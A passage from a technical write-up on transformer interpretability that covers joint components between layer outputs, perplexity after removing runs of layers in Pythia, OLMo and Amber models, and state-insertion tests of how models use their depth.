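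In seven Pythia, OLMo and Amber models, the joint part for pairs of layers grew from 0.30–0.43 times the length of the second layer's write at the first available checkpoint to 0.52–0.80 times at the end of training. For groups of six layers, the ratio grew from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. These are ratios of lengths, not shares of the write, so they can exceed 1.

Removing the joint part always raised perplexity more than removing a random vector of the same length. For groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, removing the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809, while removing a random vector multiplied it by 2.0. In Amber-7B, the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05. The random vectors spread over the entire residual stream, so a fairer control would use directions in which the model's states normally vary.

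A large joint part does not show that the first layer changed the basis, because that layer may instead have added the word "France", which the second layer needs to write "Paris". Normalization also adds slightly to the joint part. If the first layer's write is perpendicular to the state and half as long, it shrinks the old features by 11 percent in the next block's normalized input. For a linear block whose output does not depend on the new direction, this shrinkage alone would give a joint part of 0.12.

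Kim and Lim also removed runs of four layers. The table compares an early and a later run from those they report.

| Model | Original perplexity | Early run removed | Later run removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 34.7 | 23,694 (layers 3–6) | 126.5 (layers 12–15) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 8,146 (layers 3–6) | 38.8 (layers 26–29) |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 2,866 (layers 1–4) | 173.8 (layers 7–10) |
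| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 40.7 (layers 3–6) | 49.9 (layers 26–29) |

A model that tolerates losing one early layer may therefore collapse without four. Amber is the exception, and the similarity of its states (CKA) also poorly predicted which layers it could lose. Removing the two-layer run with the most similar states raised its perplexity to 55.7, while removing the one with the least similar states raised it only to 26.9. A weak joint part does not guarantee safe removal either, because a layer can do essential work that does not depend on its neighbour. In Pythia-1B, layers 1 and 2 had the weakest joint part of any neighbouring pair, but removing them raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1.

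### Inserting a state from another depth

We can also replace the state at only one token. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with short stories about family relations. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", then restored that word's original state at one layer and measured how far the model returned to its original answer. Restoring the word at the embedding recovers the answer completely, but restoring it after later tokens have collected the information through attention may have no effect. A mismatched basis cannot explain this, because the inserted state comes from the same layer in the run on the original story.

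The depth at which this happens depends on the prompt. The models generally moved information between tokens earlier when the chain of relations was longer. In several of the larger models, answers to easy stories also became readable with the logit lens several layers before answers to hard ones. Curth and colleagues therefore partly disagree with *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, which found no evidence that models use extra depth to combine intermediate results in multi-step questions. An insertion test that averages over easy and hard prompts may miss the right layer for both.

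To test for drift, we would take a token's state at the input to layer 10 and insert it at the input to layer 12. Doing this for every token is the same as skipping layers 10 and 11. The inserted state lacks what those layers would have added, so the model may fail even if every old feature has kept its direction. Three repairs help identify the cause of a failure.

| State inserted at layer 12 | Likely cause of the failure if this works |
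|---|---|
| Layer-10 state plus the average missing write | the later layers needed a constant |
| Layer-10 state after a fitted rotation, with the layer means matched | old content had turned |
| Layer-10 state plus what attention brought from other tokens | the state lacked information from the context |

The third repair is possible because attention adds up separate contributions from each token. If none of the repairs works, the MLPs in layers 10 and 11 may have computed something new from the token's own state.
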